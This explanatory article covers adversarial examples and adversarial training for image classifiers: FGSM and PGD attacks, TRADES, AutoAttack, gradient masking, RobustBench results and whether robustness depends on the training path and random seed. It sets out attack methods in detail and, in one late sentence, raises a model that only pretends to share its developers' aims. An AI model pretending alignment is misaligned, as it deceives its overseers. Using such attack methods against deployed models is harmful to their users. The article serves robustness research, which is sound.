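# Adversarial training and whether the robustness it gives depends on the training path

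## What are adversarial examples, and how does adversarial training defend against them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels it, often with high confidence, after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Adversarial training, the main defence, generates new adversarial examples throughout training and trains the model on them so that it learns to resist them. Most research concerns image classifiers, but the same ideas now apply to language models, where the altered input is a prompt.

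The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right. An adversarial change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

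Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial images made for one network also fooled networks with different initial weights, different numbers of layers, or a training set with no images in common. They had expected the exact perturbation to be an accident of the training run that produced the network. The effect was partial. Examples made for one small network caused about 20% errors on a similar one, while examples made for the second caused only 7% on the first. But larger random noise caused no errors on either. So there was evidence from the start that adversarial examples depend partly on the data as well as on the individual training run.

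### What the attacker may do

Measuring resistance to adversarial examples requires a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Work on images usually limits the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the threat model allows.

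Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as 3,072 numbers. The usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which means the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

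These budgets permit different attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A model that resists one attacker may not resist the other, so a robustness figure means little unless the threat model is stated.

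Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute anything from them. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target.

### Why small changes add up

Even a model that only computes a weighted sum can have adversarial examples. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. For some image the total is 5. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each input then contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 less to the total. Across 1,000 inputs, this lowers the total by 10, from 5 to −5, so the model no longer outputs "cat", even though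 no input changed by more than 0.1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. The score shifts by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Because the shift grows with n, the same attack on 100 inputs instead of 1,000 would move the score by only 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 0.3.

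Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. They also trained a neural network on randomly perturbed digits to see whether this would protect it, but the network still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial examples.

It is less clear whether the same argument explains the failures of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that deep networks behave almost linearly around a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured this directly and found that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This result undercuts the assumption of near-linearity, although attacks based on that assumption still work well.

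A newer account is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the set of all inputs that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class. By one measure this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the natural photographs of the class have about 10. A set that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every image, so a short step suffices to enter it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. This is a correlation, and it leaves open which of the two causes the other. (Another explanation, that networks rely on real but fragile patterns in the data, bears on what separately trained networks have in common.)

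### Finding adversarial examples with gradients

A neural network has no single weight per input, but its gradient plays the same role near a given image. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x tells the attacker, for every colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

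x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear model this is exactly the attack worked through above, and no better one exists within the budget. For a deep network it is a rough first guess, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π clips any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back to that limit. A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Starting from the original image, four steps in a constant direction would reach the edge of the permitted region, and the remaining six allow the attack to change direction.

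PGD normally starts from a random point within the budget, and different starting points lead to different adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, and that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other such attacks. The conjecture does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that these attacks fail to find.

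### Training against the attack

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples into the training data and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. But their search method was slow, and their aim was better accuracy on ordinary digits. FGSM was fast enough to make the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of those images, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

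Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its present form, as a single optimisation problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack: for fixed weights, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training: choose weights for which even that worst loss is low. If training could drive the objective close to zero, hardly any allowed perturbation of any image would fool the network. In practice neither level has an exact solution. PGD approximates the inner one, and ordinary gradient-based training approximates the outer one. A single training step runs as follows:

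1. The program draws a batch of images and labels from the training set, for example 128 of them, usually with random crops and flips.
2. For each image it picks a random starting point within the budget.
3. It holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image, for example for ten steps.
4. It computes the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
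5. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

The program then discards the adversarial examples, because they targeted weights that the network no longer has, and generates new ones for the next batch. Generating them takes most of the computation in adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

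Step 5 needs justification because the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although a different set of weights would have a different worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a downhill direction for the full objective. Neither condition strictly holds in practice, because a real network's loss has kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum. The justification is therefore largely empirical. The adversarial loss on the training images fell steadily, and the networks became more robust.

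On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. An undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues evaluated had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

In the same experiments, networks that were too small assigned one fixed class to every image when trained against a strong attack, even though ordinary training made them decent classifiers. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the boundary between classes, which has to be more complicated to keep its distance from every training image than to merely separate the images. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to resist FGSM but not PGD. One-step training can also collapse suddenly in the middle of a run, which makes it an important case for the question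 of path dependence.

### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training regularly lowers clean accuracy, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a way to control this drop. They split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake, into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

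Low natural error and low robust error can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer ignores the input, so its natural error and robust error are both 50%.

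Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In that form the loss for one image is:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) denotes the network's class probabilities for the image x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whatever the correct label is. The weight β sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability under attack. At β = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training.

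Zhang and colleagues, who write 1/λ for β, measured the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was a little over two points lower.

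One practical difference in the training step is that TRADES adds a tiny amount of random noise to the image before the attack's first step. The second term and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so an attack that started there would never move. Because the second term doesn't use labels, TRADES can also use it to train on unlabelled images.

### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation of a 3,072-number image, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

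Results can differ greatly between attacks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard type of network, on CIFAR-10 with and without their own additional module.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | With the added module | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
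| None (clean accuracy) | 85.04% | 84.37% | −0.7 |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% | +5.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | +9.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | +9.5 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | +3.0 |

A single network scores from 44% to 57%, depending on the attack. The module improves the score by over nine points under PGD but by three under AutoAttack. Revealing this difference took a different kind of attack, not more PGD steps, since the gain under PGD is the same at 20 steps as at 100. A weak attack can also make any two training runs look further apart, or closer together, than they are.

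AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, some of them improved versions of PGD, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. It needs no tuning, so different research groups can compare their results. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The set includes black-box attacks, which work without gradients, because of gradient masking.

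A model masks its gradients when they give the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, a defence might round every colour value to a coarse grid before it classifies the image. A very small change to a value then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM has no direction to follow. The network behind the rounding step is as fragile as before, and an attacker can still fool it by trying larger changes and watching the output. This mistake was common in early defences. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to get around the masking cut their robust accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

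A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so it should do at least as well. If the black-box attack does better, the network's gradients are probably misleading. The automated testing framework described in *Auto-ART* (2026) includes this comparison in its screening and uses a difference of 0.15 as its threshold. The network of Mądry and colleagues shows the expected pattern, with 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box attack and 64.2% under a black-box attack using adversarial examples from a separately trained copy.

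Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a reported robustness figure is too high. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker with a budget of more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a defence could overfit to the attack. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, which an expert designs against a particular model, and is meant to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established for each model.

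Certified robustness relies on a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. This proof is easy for the linear model from earlier. Its score is 5, and a budget of ε can change the score by at most 1,000 × 0.1 × ε = 100ε, so the score stays positive and the prediction holds for any ε below 0.05. The exact calculation is usually infeasible for a deep network, so certification programs compute an upper bound on how far the output can move. The share of test images that pass is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A loose certification bound rejects some images that are in fact safe, so a model with a low certified figure may still be robust. RobustBench accepts certified models but ranks mainly by accuracy under attack, and the figures below all come from attacks.

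### Where CIFAR-10 stands in 2026

The best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It combines an adversarially trained network with a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations of the network's internal signals around their average values. This technique is applied after training, so the result is only partly due to adversarial training. The previous best robust accuracies were 70.69% and 71.07% in 2023, and 73.71% in 2024. All 98 models that Bunzel counts in this category date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard has changed little since.

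Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, but by less than it used to. The leading model is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and the 98 models are on average 12 points behind it. Part of that average gap is due to older architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the gap is 7.6 points.

Much of the recent progress came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 images, which a separate image generator produced in quantities of up to 100 million. They then fitted a formula to the results:

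L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. B and E both depend on the quality of the synthetic images. According to the fit, N and D should grow at roughly the same rate, and earlier work had used networks that were too large for their training sets. Using the fit to choose N and D, with more compute, produced the 73.71% model.

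The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, regardless of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the remaining 10% was a fault of the test, so they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model. Three people and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. For 727 of them, the original label no longer seemed right because the object had become unrecognisable or looked convincingly like something else. Average human accuracy comes to 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, if we assume that people would classify all the other test images correctly. The study was small, all three people belonged to the research team, and they did not see the other images. Still, the result suggests that a score of 75% should be compared with about 90%, and that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some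 of these tiny pictures show.

Closing the rest of the gap by scale alone looks impractical. Their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, which shares some authors with the scaling study, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) still described robustness on CIFAR-10 as unsolved and the scaling of existing methods as highly inefficient. But they found that adversarial training had large effects in bigger systems. They compared three similar models that answer questions about images. On a set of attacked benchmarks, the model without adversarial training averaged 1.0, the one with a moderate amount averaged 20.1, and the one that had it throughout averaged 61.5.

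Scaling up data or model size without adversarial training improves robustness less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models, most of which had no adversarial training. Ten times more training data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the attack success rate, and ten times more parameters with a drop of about 13 points. The attacks were black-box, had no size limit, and included visible shapes drawn over the picture and changes of artistic style, so these results are weak evidence about robustness within the 8/255 budget.

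### What goes into one training run

Each robust accuracy above was measured on particular trained networks, and the training runs that produced them involved both randomness and choices. A run starts from random initial weights, goes through the data in a random order, crops and flips the images at random, and starts each attack from a random point. A single number, the random seed, usually fixes all of these. The choices include the optimiser, the schedule by which its step size (the learning rate) shrinks over time, the number and size of the attack steps, and when to stop training. Gonçalves and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent for 100 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 that they divide by ten after passes 75 and 90. Bartoldson and colleagues lower theirs smoothly and keep a running average of the weights. The min-max objective defines what a good set of weights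 is, but it does not specify these details or determine which set a given run will reach. The first adversarial training papers include a small test of the effect of randomness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their final digit classifier five times with different seeds, and four of the runs had an error rate of 0.77% while the fifth had 0.83%. These error rates are for clean digits, though, and steady clean accuracy does not guarantee steady robust accuracy.

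## What would it mean for robustness to depend on the training path?

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process. These details include the seed, the order of the stages, the optimiser and the stopping point, but not the task or the data. The more robustness depends on the path, the more two models trained with the same published recipe can differ in how well they resist attack.

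Hebbar and Hubinger treat path dependence as a cluster of separate properties. These five matter most for robustness:

- Variance across runs is how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes.
- Sensitivity to small changes of setup is how much they differ when, for example, two laboratories use the same architecture and method but implement the details differently.
- Distinct clusters exist if every run ends in one of a few kinds of outcome. Ten runs that all have a robust accuracy near either 20% or 50% are clustered, while ten runs spread evenly between those figures are not.
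- Sensitivity to early interventions is how much a temporary change in the early or middle part of training, such as a small amount of adversarial training, alters the final model.
- Survival of early structure is whether the network still uses at the end what it learned at the start. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) asks a similar question about ordinary CIFAR-10 training: which parts of final performance come from the starting point, and which parts of its influence does training erase?

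Hebbar and Hubinger group these properties because they "hypothesize without proof" that they are correlated. They note that a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that when a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) predicts the final model well, a separate run predicts it poorly, and vice versa. They leave open whether that is true. In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger described a case where it fails. If all runs follow the same course, both an early checkpoint and a separate run predict the final model. So we can't infer the other properties from a measurement of one.

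### How often, on which inputs, and with what features

The aspect of robustness being compared also matters. Two models can fail equally often but on different inputs, or fail on the same inputs while using different internal features.

In an invented example, two runs of the same training recipe produce models A and B, and an evaluator attacks both on the same 100 images. Each model fails on 45 images, but they have only 20 of these failures in common.

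| | B fails | B withstands the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| A withstands the attack | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Both models have a robust accuracy of 55%, so a leaderboard would score them the same. But B fails on 25 of the 55 images on which A is safe. That is about 45%, the same as B's failure rate on all 100 images, so knowing A's result on an image doesn't help predict B's.

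Error consistency puts a number on this overlap. It compares the observed agreement, p_obs, with the agreement expected if the two models failed independently, p_exp:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

A and B both fail on 20 of the 100 images and both succeed on 30, so they agree on half of them (p_obs = 0.50). Independent models with these failure rates would agree on 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 of the images on average. This gives κ ≈ −0.01, which is chance level. If A and B had failed on the same 45 images, κ would be 1.

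*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for two models with equal accuracy, κ is the share of outcomes that one model would have to copy from the other if the remaining outcomes were independent. In the example, a κ of 0.5 would correspond to about 33 shared failures.

κ has a lower maximum when A and B have different accuracies. If B failed on only 20 images, all of them among A's 45 failures, κ would be only 0.47. κ is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that its 95% confidence interval could be about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, so 100 images are enough for an illustration but not for a study. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would narrow the interval to roughly 0.04.

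Models with similar outputs may have dissimilar internal features, so the features need a separate comparison. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the activity of intermediate layers. Whether two representations count as different depends on the measure. For example, most measures ignore the order of the neurons because the numbering is arbitrary.

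Networks that learn the same features can still encode them differently. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton trained networks on three simple tasks along two paths. On one path, training and test performance improved together, while on the other, test performance improved only after a long period of overtraining, a pattern known as grokking. The networks learned the same features either way, but their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten. The comparison did not involve attacks, so it's unclear whether such a difference would affect robustness. It might matter when the threat model changes, since two models that fail alike at 8/255 may fail differently at a larger budget.

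### Seeds that agree and interventions that don't

The obvious test of path dependence is to train with several seeds and compare the results. In the replies to Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because their results replicate so well. Another took the other side of the bet and described a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, that learned one decision boundary on toy data under ordinary training. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights for only the first 100 or so steps, the network settled on a different boundary and kept it for at least 5,000 steps.

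The second commenter argued that almost every seed may reach the same end state while a simple, deliberate change to training reaches another. Suppose only one seed in 10¹⁵ leads to the alternative state. Researchers would almost certainly never find it by rerunning the recipe, but a brief penalty early in training could still lead there every time. The first commenter accepted that this was probably possible, but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across normal training runs.

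This is partly a disagreement about words, and Hebbar and Hubinger's list can include both seed variance and sensitivity to intervention. If twenty seeds all give 50% robust accuracy, that is good evidence that a twenty-first will too, but it is no evidence about a run that starts with clean images and adds adversarial examples halfway through. Most experiments also use fewer than twenty seeds. If five runs agree, up to 45% of seeds could still give a different outcome, at 95% confidence.

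Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two effects experimentally in ordinary training. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies and added a small perturbation to the weights of one. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order, with the same random choices, so any later difference came from the perturbation. They compared the final networks partly by measuring how much the training loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A large rise means the networks have settled in separate low-loss regions.

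Changing a single weight early in training sent the copies to separate regions, but the same change later did not. Networks that had become stable to ordinary training noise still diverged when the perturbation was large enough, which supports the second commenter's distinction. The experiment compared weights and internal activity but did not test the networks against adversarial attacks, so two copies in separate regions might still be equally robust.

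### Does machine learning have one answer?

Another commenter, Robert Kirk, doubted that a single answer holds for most of machine learning. He expected some training processes to be highly path dependent and others not, and suggested asking about each process separately. Hubinger agreed and added that researchers should treat path dependence as something they can influence by choosing the training process.

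Kirk also noted that low path dependence is hard to prove, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs. This standard is especially hard to meet for robustness, because two models that agree on every natural photograph may still disagree on altered ones, and an attacker will search for those.

Path dependence may differ between stages of one model's training. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, which its author labels highly speculative, guesses that it is low to moderate in pretraining and moderate to high in reinforcement learning. The model produces its own training examples there. If the first few good answers happen to use British spelling, training may reward British spelling too, and the next round of answers will contain more of it.

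Adversarial training has a similar feedback loop, because each new batch of adversarial examples targets the current weights. Once two runs differ, they no longer train on the same images, even if they draw the same photographs in the same order. This could amplify small differences between the runs, but it could also shrink them, because each run trains on examples aimed at its own weaknesses.

### Early features and late reorganisation

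Hebbar and Hubinger suggest several mechanisms for high and low path dependence. One that would make it high is that features the network learns early may remove the gradient that later ones need. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how this can happen with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. With two classes, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong class. That probability is 0.5 when the network is undecided, but drops to 0.01, fifty times less, once a quickly learned feature makes the network 99% sure of the right answer. Any other feature in that example then has little effect on training, even if it would have been more reliable.

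In the paper's toy example, two classes of points could almost be separated by their horizontal position. The network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift made the classes separable by horizontal position alone, the network ignored the vertical coordinate and learned a boundary so close to the points that small perturbations could push them across it. Neither longer training nor a different optimiser fixed this.

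On CIFAR-10, adding a penalty on large output scores raised average accuracy under PGD from 30.1% to 67.7% over ten runs, while clean accuracy barely changed. The penalty was meant to stop the learning of one feature from suppressing the learning of others. PGD was the only attack in this comparison, so masked gradients could account for some of the gain. The result is also indirect evidence for path dependence, because the penalty changes the objective as well as the path.

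If this mechanism dominates, what a network learns first should limit how robust it can become, and a test partway through training should predict the final result fairly well. Robustness could still vary little between seeds, since the same fragile feature might be the quickest to learn in every run and starve the others of gradient. But in adversarial training, an attack that exploits the fragile feature makes the network wrong again, which restores the gradient. Experiments would have to show whether this is enough to undo the network's early reliance on that feature.

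The main mechanism that would make path dependence low is a late phase change that erases early structure. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports a candidate for such a change in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The network began to resist PGD only after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack was almost equal to its clean accuracy. The paper calls this delayed robustness.

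Their explanation relies on the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a linear function in each. Late in training, the borders between regions moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. The network became smoother around each image, so a small perturbation had less effect.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the link with a stronger attack, AutoAttack, and again found that robustness rose as the borders moved away. They connect the movement to a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. Setting the four largest to zero in a small language model cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, while removing four random values left it at 57%. But clean accuracy also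 fell, from 63% to 26%, so the intervention damaged much more than robustness. The attack budgets were also small. On handwritten digits, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03, about an eighth of what Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed.

If late reorganisation dominates, path dependence should be low, with differences between seeds fading as long as every run continues past the change. A robustness test before the change will be misleading, so the stopping point matters a great deal. With 128 images per step, 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 39,000 steps, so a run of that length would end partway through the change that Humayun and colleagues observed. The effect is also sensitive to the setup. They found that delayed robustness appeared much later or not at all when the network used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals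 inside a network during training.

### Who needs to know

Readers of a published robustness figure need to know whether it describes the training method or one set of weights. The distinction matters little to someone who downloads the tested weights, but someone who retrains the model can count on similar robustness only if it varies little with the random seed and the training setup. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to either kind of variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found large differences in certified robustness between networks with nearly equal accuracy.

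Retraining also requires a full description of the original run. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that training updates do not commute, so applying update A and then B can give different weights than applying B and then A. Yet reports often don't state the exact order of the data or whether the optimiser's momentum, which accumulates past gradients, was reset between phases.

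If path dependence is high, an evaluator who tests one checkpoint can rely more on the result for later checkpoints of the same run, since properties that appear early tend to persist. The evaluator can rely on it less for a retrained copy, which may fail on many inputs that the original withstood, as B does in the invented example.

A developer has to decide when to use adversarial training. If structure that forms early survives, using it near the start could shape everything that follows. Hebbar and Hubinger also describe the possibility that adversarial training in the middle of a run produces only "shallow patches" that later training erases, in which case the developer would have to apply it near the end or throughout. In his talk, Hubinger asks whether adversarial training could leave a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

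## How much does robustness change when only the random seed changes?

Repeated runs of many-step adversarial training usually differ by a few tenths of a percentage point in robust accuracy. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times by the standard method and attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 52.80%, 52.28%, 52.74%, 52.55% and 52.63%, with a mean of 52.60% and a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Five runs of their own method, which softens the training labels using a running average of the network's weights, averaged 54.91% with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The worst of these runs beat the best run of the standard method by almost two points.

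Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, found a similar spread on a harder dataset. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, altered so that the most common class had ten times as many training images as the rarest. Robust accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Clean accuracy varied more than robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.27, whereas it varied less in Wu and colleagues' runs of standard adversarial training.

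The agreement holds under AutoAttack too. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) reports a mean accuracy of 55.19% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points for three TRADES runs of a WideResNet-28-10, a larger residual network than the ResNet-18. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.12 to 1.4 points. But the same experiments cover ten combinations of method, network and dataset, with three runs of each. If the true spread is the same in all ten, pooling the 30 runs gives an estimate of about 0.14 points, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.21.

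Some variants of adversarial training vary more from run to run. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) describes a method for resisting attacks in three norms and reports standard deviations mostly around 0.5 points over four runs. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) covers attacks limited to a few pixels and reports standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.7 over three runs.

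| Training method and data | Attack | Runs | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 (Wu and colleagues) | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 52.60% | 0.18 |
| Self-distillation, long-tailed CIFAR-100 (Cho and colleagues) | PGD, 20 steps | 5 | 22.31% | 0.15 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*) | AutoAttack | 3 | 55.19% | 0.23 |
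| TRADES, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*) | AutoAttack | 3 | 57.05% | 0.17 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*) | AutoAttack | 3 | 29.93% | 0.14 |
| Multi-norm method, CIFAR-10 (*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training*) | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 4 | 43.1% | 0.61 |

Very little of this variation comes from the attack. The *RobustBench* paper (2020) describes running AutoAttack on four trained models, with four different attack seeds for each, and the robust accuracies hardly changed.

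None of these experiments used more than five seeds for a single recipe. That is enough to estimate the typical spread well, but probably too few to catch a rare bad run. Even if 30 runs all gave similar results, nearly one run in ten could still turn out differently, at 95% confidence.

### Why runs differ at all

The seed fixes the initial weights, the data order and the other deliberate random choices, but not everything that varies between runs. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may add them in whatever order they finish, which can change the result because of rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Kwok and colleagues count this hardware nondeterminism, along with data order and augmentation, among the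 sources of noise in training.

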